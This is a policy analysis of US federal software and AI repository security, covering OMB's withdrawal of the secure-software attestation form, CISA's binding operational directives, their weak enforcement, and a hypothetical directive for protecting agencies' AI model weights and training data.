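The main deterrent was legal. The form warned that willfully giving false information might violate 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the criminal law against lying to the federal government. An honest mistake would not be a crime, since the signer attested only "to the best of my knowledge". Nicholas Leiserson, a White House cyber official under Biden, told Cybersecurity Dive that the attestation also made it easier to bring a claim against a vendor that failed to meet its obligations. James Lewis, a former government official, thought fear of liability burdened companies more than the paperwork did.

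Just before he left office, Biden tried to add a way to check the attestations. His January 2025 order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), stated that some suppliers promised to follow good practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed. Under the order, suppliers would send CISA supporting evidence with their attestations. CISA would check that every form was complete and continuously test a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director would publish the results, naming the suppliers, and could refer attestations that failed to the Attorney General.

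CISA was to start its checks only after federal purchasing rules changed. President Trump deleted the plan in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), before the rules had changed. The separate rulemaking to put attestations into federal contracts, open since 2023, was still unfinished in February 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

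### Little evidence either way

Agencies adopted the form. GSA (2024) had its own version by May 2024, and NASA had an approved copy of the Department of Homeland Security (2024) form by August. But there are no known public figures on how many suppliers signed, how many agencies collected every form they needed, or whether signing made any product safer. OMB had said that by June 2024 it would start counting the products that fell short, and no published results of that count are known.

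The available numbers don't measure the form's effects. GAO found that CISA, NIST and OMB had fully completed 16 of the 17 leadership requirements in the software supply chain part of Biden's 2021 order, but that finding counts steps the government took and predates the first deadline for attestations. Federal Times' *Many software makers will miss Biden's cybersecurity deadline today* (2024) describes a survey in which 84% of respondents, mostly software contractors, had not set up SBOMs, the component lists that CISA's guide recommends. However, the form didn't require SBOMs, the survey covered only about 100 people, and the company behind it sells supply chain security.

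Reports from vendors suggest that agencies applied the requirement unevenly. Ari Schwartz, who advises companies on cybersecurity at the law firm Venable, told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies sent extra questions and others asked companies to vouch for products long past the end of their support.

The full requirement lasted only about 16 months, a short time to detect a drop in break-ins even if someone had been measuring them.

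### What OMB withdrew in January 2026

On January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded both memoranda. Vought (2026) gave three reasons in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*: the old policy imposed "unproven and burdensome" accounting that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, diverted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, and neglected insecure hardware. The White House had made the first complaint in almost the same words seven months earlier, in *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025).

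| | Under M-22-18 and M-23-16 | Under M-26-05 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signed attestation | Required for most purchased software | Optional |
| Supplier that cannot attest | Agency needs an extension from OMB | Agency decides |
| SBOM | Optional | Optional |
| Inventory | Software | Software and hardware |
| Standard for judging suppliers | Common minimum, plus any agency additions | Each agency's own risk assessment |

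Agency heads remain responsible for the security of whatever runs on their networks, and agencies must write their own policies for checking software and hardware. Agencies can still use CISA's form, the SSDF and CISA's templates for listing components. CISA has kept working on these resources. *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that CISA published updated minimum contents for an SBOM in July 2026. All of these resources are now voluntary, like the open source guide CISA published that month.

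Even the duties that survived are hard to meet. FedScoop's *EPA watchdog finds lack of IT systems inventory, software asset management data* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked a complete and accurate inventory of its information systems. An agency that does not know all the systems it has cannot base its policy on a sound risk assessment.

### One standard or many

One argument for a uniform baseline is that some agencies would otherwise do very little. Before the form existed, GAO reviewed how 23 civilian agencies managed the risks of buying technology and found that 18 had not begun to implement an agency-wide strategy. Friedman argued that the form was meant for agencies without the resources to design their own approach. It also gave them a common basis for comparison. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) calls it one of the few standardized cybersecurity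 requirements for contractors across all agencies.

A common standard also strengthens the government's bargaining position. A small agency cannot persuade a large software company to change how it builds its products, but the whole government might. Leiserson told CyberScoop that M-22-18 was meant to use the government's purchasing power to influence the market (*OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*). Private customers would have benefited too, since they buy much of the same software.

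Supporters of tailoring answer that a form can take effort to complete without improving security. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, called self-attestation a "check-box exercise". A program that books meeting rooms needed the same statement as one that pays veterans' benefits, although a flaw in the benefits program could do far more harm. An agency with a limited budget might reasonably skip the form for the booking program and spend the money on testers to attack the benefits program. The form also covered only software, so a supplier could sign it truthfully while selling a device with a counterfeit chip.

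The point about uneven risk is the strongest of these, but M-22-18 already allowed for it. Agencies could ask for an outside assessment or an SBOM where the risk was higher, and NIST recommended closer monitoring and more detailed evidence in those cases. The gap on hardware is also real, but the remedy is to add a hardware requirement. M-26-05 requires agencies to write a hardware policy but lets them decide what it contains.

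Withdrawing the common form to reduce paperwork could easily increase it. Suppose a company sells one product to 24 agencies. Under the common form, it could give all of them the same attestation, which by CISA's estimate took 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete. If each agency required its own form and each took as long, the company would need 80 hours. Even the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that praised the withdrawal, urged the White House to guard against inconsistent agency rules.

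Vought was right that the form was unproven, but the replacement is unproven too. As Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck pointed out, M-26-05 refers agencies to the same SSDF on which the form was based. The form's worst weakness was that nobody routinely checked the answers. Greene, one of its harshest critics, also blamed poor software security on a lack of verifiable attestation and enforceable liability. Biden's sampling plan would have addressed part of that problem, and it is a pity that the government cancelled it before learning whether it worked.

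### Repositories that agencies run themselves

The form would have covered few of the AI files that agencies now share. M-22-18 excluded software that agencies develop themselves, though agencies were only expected to take "appropriate steps" to develop it securely. Free open source software was also exempt, so an agency that downloaded an open-weight model needed no attestation from the developer.

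The attestation requirement applied to some models built by contractors but not others. If the VA hired a company to build its benefits model and could ensure secure practices at every stage from design to maintenance, the model would count as the VA's own and be exempt. If the VA bought a finished product, the company would have to attest. The agency's chief information officer decided doubtful cases.

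The government's bargaining power matters little when an agency runs its own server, because there is no seller to influence. The government can still use that power with commercial hosts, through FedRAMP.

Comparable security requirements matter more for shared models than for purchased software, because each agency depends on how well the others guard their copies and signing keys. With a common minimum, each pair of agencies would not have to negotiate its own security terms. Small agencies would also benefit, because they are even less likely to have someone who knows how to protect a weights file than someone who can question a software vendor.

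The case for tailoring also applies to AI models, since a public solar model and a confidential fraud model need different protection against theft. A short common minimum with stricter levels above it would allow for that difference. It would have to cover more than the old form did, because CISA's four groups of practices did not mention model weights or training data.

Paperwork should be less of a problem if the baseline does not rely on signatures. Agencies already have to assess their systems before authorizing them, and software can check many repository settings directly. CISA's own leak shows why a scan is more informative than a signed statement. An official there could have signed a statement about encrypting credentials "to the extent practicable" while the agency's private repositories contained exposed secrets.

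Enforcement would have to work differently for an agency's own repositories. An agency can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not attest, but that penalty does not apply to code the agency produces itself. Someone else would need to set a deadline and follow up, or the authorizing official would have to refuse to let the repository operate.

A baseline that depends on an OMB memorandum is also easy to undo. CISA spent about a year and a half turning OMB's instruction into a final form, and OMB ended the requirement with a two-page memorandum. The SHARE IT Act gives OMB a firmer basis for repository guidance because only Congress can repeal the duty to issue it, but OMB could still remove any security practices from that guidance. Vought's view that no single method suits every agency makes it doubtful that OMB would add many now. CISA's binding operational directives are another legal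 route, and they do not depend on OMB writing the requirement first.

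## How CISA can compel agencies: binding operational directives

Binding operational directives are compulsory for civilian agencies. CISA's list of them goes back to 2015 and includes orders to fix software flaws, secure email and remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. A directive is the strongest tool CISA has for setting a baseline for AI repositories, but CISA can't penalize an agency that ignores one.

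### Who issues a directive and who must obey

The power to issue binding operational directives comes from FISMA, the federal information security law. The law, in U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2024), defines a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect government systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The Secretary of Homeland Security formally holds this power, and CISA exercises it. Because the definition includes risks, CISA could issue a directive before anyone steals an agency's model. CISA's own GitHub leak and the break-in at Hugging Face would probably be enough to justify one.

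The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult OMB on directives, which are supposed to implement OMB's policies. OMB can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with those policies, so CISA could hardly keep one in force against OMB's wishes. The President can also give the Secretary instructions.

OMB's withdrawal of the software attestation form does not rule out a repository directive, because that decision concerned what agencies demand from their suppliers, and a repository directive could be limited to how agencies configure their own systems. CISA must consult NIST on any directive that implements NIST standards, and no directive may conflict with the compulsory standards that the Secretary of Commerce issues.

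Each agency's head is responsible for complying with binding operational directives. The law exempts national security systems, as well as Defense Department and intelligence systems if a breach of their information would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission. Read literally, the law might give CISA authority over some routine military systems, but CISA doesn't claim it. CISA official Chris Butera told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the agency's authorities "only extend to the federal civilian executive branch".

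The Energy Department is a civilian agency, so a directive could cover an unclassified battery model at one of its laboratories, but not a model on the same laboratory's classified network.

The Secretary can also issue an emergency directive when a particular threat or incident seriously endangers an agency. For example, if attackers stole the keys that agencies use to sign their models, CISA could order every civilian agency to replace its keys. Emergency directives are poorly suited to setting a permanent baseline, because the law requires them to last for the shortest practicable time and use the least intrusive means.

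### When an agency does not comply

CISA can require progress reports, monitor what agencies do and offer technical help. Since January 2021 it has had the power to search agencies' systems for threats and vulnerabilities without their permission. It could therefore look for exposed passwords in a VA repository even if the VA objected. When a threat is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow, the Secretary of Homeland Security can notify an agency and then authorize the use of CISA's intrusion-blocking tools on its network.

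CISA cannot fine an agency, cut its budget, discipline its chief information officer or withdraw a repository's authorization to operate. The earlier directive on known exploited flaws required agencies to report progress but did not penalize them for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

OMB has stronger tools, because FISMA lets it enforce compliance under another law that includes powers to restrict an agency's technology spending. CISA helps OMB oversee compliance, so it can report persistent failures to OMB. However, cutting the technology budget of an agency that is late with its security work could easily delay that work further. Publishing a list of agencies that have fallen behind might work better and would cost little, but attackers could also use the list to choose targets.

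### The model: directive 25-01 on cloud settings

CISA's *BOD 25-01*, issued in December 2024, would be a good model for AI repositories. It covers cloud services, where a company runs the service but each agency controls its own space, called a tenant, and chooses settings such as who can log in and how. CISA said that poor settings had led to break-ins.

CISA had already written lists of secure settings through a project called Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA). Each list marks some settings "shall" and others "should". The directive made the "shall" settings compulsory and left the rest to the agencies. At first it covered only Microsoft's office software, but CISA can add other products by publishing lists for them.

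Agencies had to take four steps:

1. By February 21, 2025, give CISA the name of every tenant and the office that owned it, then update this inventory each year.
2. By April 25, install CISA's checking tools and begin reporting the results, either through an automatic feed or in a file every quarter.
3. By June 20, put the required settings in place.
4. From then on, apply the settings to any new tenant and start monitoring it before authorizing it to operate.

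Unlike the attestation form, *BOD 25-01* has a checking tool, which compares a tenant's actual settings with CISA's list and reports any failures. CISA's online list of required settings links to instructions for fixing each one. Officials don't have to interpret a phrase such as "reasonable steps", because the directive requires specific settings, such as blocking the older login method.

The directive lets an agency's authorizing official accept the risk of leaving out a required setting for operational reasons, but the agency must explain the decision in its report to CISA. This exception is sensible because a setting that is harmless at one agency could break an important program at another, but it also gives a reluctant agency a way to avoid the work.

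CISA must also update each list at least once a year, or that list automatically drops out of the directive. This rule would suit AI, where advice quickly goes out of date, but a requirement could also lapse just because CISA was short of staff.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed the June deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The inspector general also said that CISA lacks the power to compel agencies to carry out its directives.

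*The Directive Was Binding. The Compliance Was Optional* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the same findings, reports that 86% of 102 agencies missed the deadline and 76% still had not complied eight months later. If so, the number of compliant agencies rose only from about 14 to about 24. The post adds that the inspector general made no recommendations.

These percentages don't show how far short each agency fell. An agency missing one setting may count as noncompliant, just like one that had done nothing. Still, the result is discouraging, because this directive should have been fairly easy to follow. It covered one company's widely used software, and CISA supplied the list of settings and the tool to check them. AI repositories run on several platforms, and CISA has not published a list of required settings for any of them.

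### The June 2026 directive

On June 4, 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would soon issue a directive to carry out President Trump's AI executive order of June 2. Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026) predicted that the directive would set deadlines for fixing flaws in AI systems themselves, such as poisoned training data.

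The directive that CISA issued on June 10 is almost certainly the one Andersen meant, but it is about updating ordinary software. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), titled "Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk", mentions AI because attackers may use it to exploit a flaw sooner after the software's developer releases a fix. Agencies must consider four questions about each flaw:

- Can people reach the affected system from outside?
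- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes whether a flaw is in the catalog, whether it gives an attacker total control and whether it can be exploited automatically, so the agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Less dangerous flaws have longer deadlines, and some can wait until the system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

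Agencies had until August 7, 2026 to update their policies and must start meeting the new deadlines by December 7. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA has already set similarly short deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday, October 27, reports one such order, which covers flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

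The directive covers a repository's software but does little about the AI files stored in it. Suppose NASA's model-sharing hub is open to the internet, and criminals are using an automated attack to take over hubs that run the same software. NASA would have three days to install the fix and look for signs of a break-in. That would help protect every model on the hub.

But the directive relies on a public catalog of numbered software flaws. If an intruder had altered Surya's weights, the file would have no catalog number and no update to install. This approach also doesn't address leaked upload keys or teams that overwrite old versions of their models. As of early December 2026, no known CISA directive specifically requires agencies to protect model weights or training data.

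### A repository directive on the same pattern

The following example is hypothetical and not a CISA proposal. Suppose CISA issued a directive on AI repositories on March 1, 2027, and gave agencies as much time for each step as directive 25-01 did.

| Date | What agencies would do | What CISA would do |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Name an official responsible for the work | Publish required settings for each common platform |
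| May 6, 2027 | List every repository that holds AI code, weights or training data | Combine the lists and protect them |
| July 8, 2027 | Run the checking tool and start reporting | Help agencies install the tool |
| September 2, 2027 | Put the settings in place and explain any exceptions | Review the exceptions |
| March 1, 2028 | Have an up-to-date inventory | Report on progress to OMB |

For each repository, the inventory would list the owner, the host, the kinds of files, and whether access is public, government-only or restricted. Agencies could start with the metadata they must publish under the SHARE IT Act. That metadata might leave out datasets and some weights, so agencies would also have to ask their AI teams about those. CISA would need to protect the combined list, because it would show an attacker where the government keeps its most valuable models.

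The checking tool would have read-only access to a repository's settings. On NASA's hub, it might find that teams can overwrite published models and that two upload keys never expire. NASA could fix the first problem by changing a setting. It could replace one key immediately, but the other belongs to an old training system that cannot use temporary keys. The authorizing official might accept the risk of keeping that key for six months, and NASA's next report would then show one explained exception instead of the earlier three failures.

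CISA should forbid exceptions for a few settings. For example, an agency should never need to let anyone on the internet upload a new version of its model. For other settings, each exception could have an end date, so that a temporary problem doesn't become permanent.

A tool can check that every model has a valid signature, but not that the model behaves well or that someone has read the security alerts. Assessors would have to check those when the agency seeks authorization for the repository. CISA would also need a different version of the tool for each platform. It could start with GitHub, which several agencies already use for code, and add model hubs later, much as directive 25-01 started with Microsoft's software.

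The deadlines in the table are probably too optimistic, since many agencies missed the deadlines for cloud settings. CISA could first require the inventory and the tool everywhere, then set the earliest deadline for repositories with restricted weights. An agency with 500 repositories might have only five of these, and it could fix them long before the rest.

### Commercial hosts and contractors

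A directive binds the agency that uses a commercial host but not the company that runs it. CISA could tell NASA how to configure its account on GitHub or Hugging Face if the account counts as part of a federal information system. CISA couldn't tell either company how to secure its own servers, so a directive would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

CISA has indirect influence over hosts. In an extreme case, it could order agencies to stop using one, as the Department of Homeland Security did with Kaspersky's products in 2017. Kaspersky sued and lost. Since 2019, the law has explicitly allowed the Secretary to issue a binding operational directive without first notifying a private company.

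FedRAMP is the more practical route. It had planned to make new rules on software flaws compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued the June 2026 directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the deadline up to December 7, 2026. Services that still don't follow the rules after March 7, 2027 will lose their certification.

CISA's order to agencies led to a stricter deadline for companies, with a penalty that CISA cannot impose on agencies. A repository directive might have the same effect on GitHub and other certified hosts, but it would have little effect on a host that has no certification and doesn't want one.

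The June 2026 directive applies to systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, including contractor-owned systems that process federal data, but not to every device in a contractor's back office, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). CISA also told agencies to review their contracts to make sure that contractors' work would let the agencies comply.

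A repository directive would almost certainly not cover a contractor's personal GitHub account, like the one in CISA's leak. Nobody ran that account on the agency's behalf, and CISA could not have inventoried it because its security staff did not know it existed. But the directive could require agencies to block uploads from government computers to personal accounts and to forbid such uploads in their contracts.

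### CISA's staff and standing

A repository directive would be a lot of work for CISA. Its staff would have to write the settings, maintain the tools, and answer questions and review exception requests from about a hundred agencies. Nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

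Andersen has said CISA plans to hire 300 people, which would replace fewer than a third of those who left. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin has said the department has a plan to rebuild CISA over the next year. This is hard to reconcile with the administration's budget for fiscal year 2027, which proposed cutting almost 900 more positions and over $700 million.

In August 2026, House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work. GAO had not decided whether to do so when Greig reported the request, and CISA did not respond to questions about the letter, so it is hard to tell how much the losses have hurt the directive program. CISA can still act quickly, since it issued the June directive only eight days after the AI executive order, though its staff may have started the work much earlier.

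CISA also had no confirmed director as of August 2026. The last one, Jen Easterly, left at the end of the Biden administration, and a later nominee withdrew. Andersen took over as acting director after the department removed Madhu Gottumukkala from the position in February. In June, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the data company Palantir, was reportedly a leading candidate. An acting director can issue directives, as Andersen has done, but may have more trouble than a confirmed one persuading the heads of large departments to fund compliance.

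The June executive order gave CISA a part in setting up a clearinghouse for information on AI vulnerabilities, Daily Security Review reported. But CISA had no visible part in the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that President Trump announced in October to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. That had not changed by November, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

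Being left out of the task force doesn't reduce CISA's legal power to issue directives. Its exclusion could matter when agencies miss a deadline, because CISA would then need support from OMB and the White House.

### Which agency should set the standard

There is a good case for a single standard. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that several experts considered fragmented regulation a key problem for people who use AI to defend computer systems. GAO listed more consistent cybersecurity requirements as one option for policymakers but did not recommend any particular option.

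| Possible standard-setter | Power over civilian agencies | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Can issue compulsory directives but not penalties | Can check many agencies with the same tool | Lost staff and credibility |
| NIST | Some standards are compulsory, but its AI overlays will be optional | Writes detailed controls with public comment | Slow, and does not monitor agencies |
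| NSA | Advisory only | Long experience of foreign spies | May publish guidance in classified form |
| Each agency | Full control of its own systems | Knows its own models best | Other agencies must trust its choices |

NIST is the best choice to write the technical controls. It already maintains the catalog that agencies use, and companies and researchers can comment on its drafts before they become final. But its overlay for AI developers is not due until 2027 at the earliest, and NIST has no staff to check whether the VA has followed it.

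The NSA knows more than the others about protecting secrets from foreign states. Its advice would be valuable for a model that helps find software flaws, but less so for the Medicare agency's fraud model, which criminals are more likely to steal than foreign states are. Giving the NSA authority over civilian repositories would require a change in the law, and some people would object to an intelligence agency overseeing systems that hold patients' records.

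Leaving the decision to each agency fits OMB's current policy. The VA knows better than CISA which of its models contain traces of patient records, and it should be free to set stricter rules for them. But if the Medicare agency receives a copy of one of these models and stores it carelessly, the VA's precautions no longer protect the patients.

CISA is the best placed of the four to turn a short list of controls into an order and check the results. Outside experts still look to it for this kind of work. In October, two weeks after covering the missed cloud deadlines, Starks (2026) reported in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that a coalition wanted a new directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. Government auditors had found that agencies were not meeting existing requirements for operational technology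 either, so another order may not be enough on its own.

Enforcement is the weak point, and none of the four can fix it alone. OMB would have to press agencies that fall behind, but it may not, because it prefers to let them assess their own risks. Authorizing officials could help with new repositories by refusing to let them open until they pass the checks, as directive 25-01 requires for new cloud tenants. Existing repositories are harder, because shutting one down also cuts off every agency that depends on its models.
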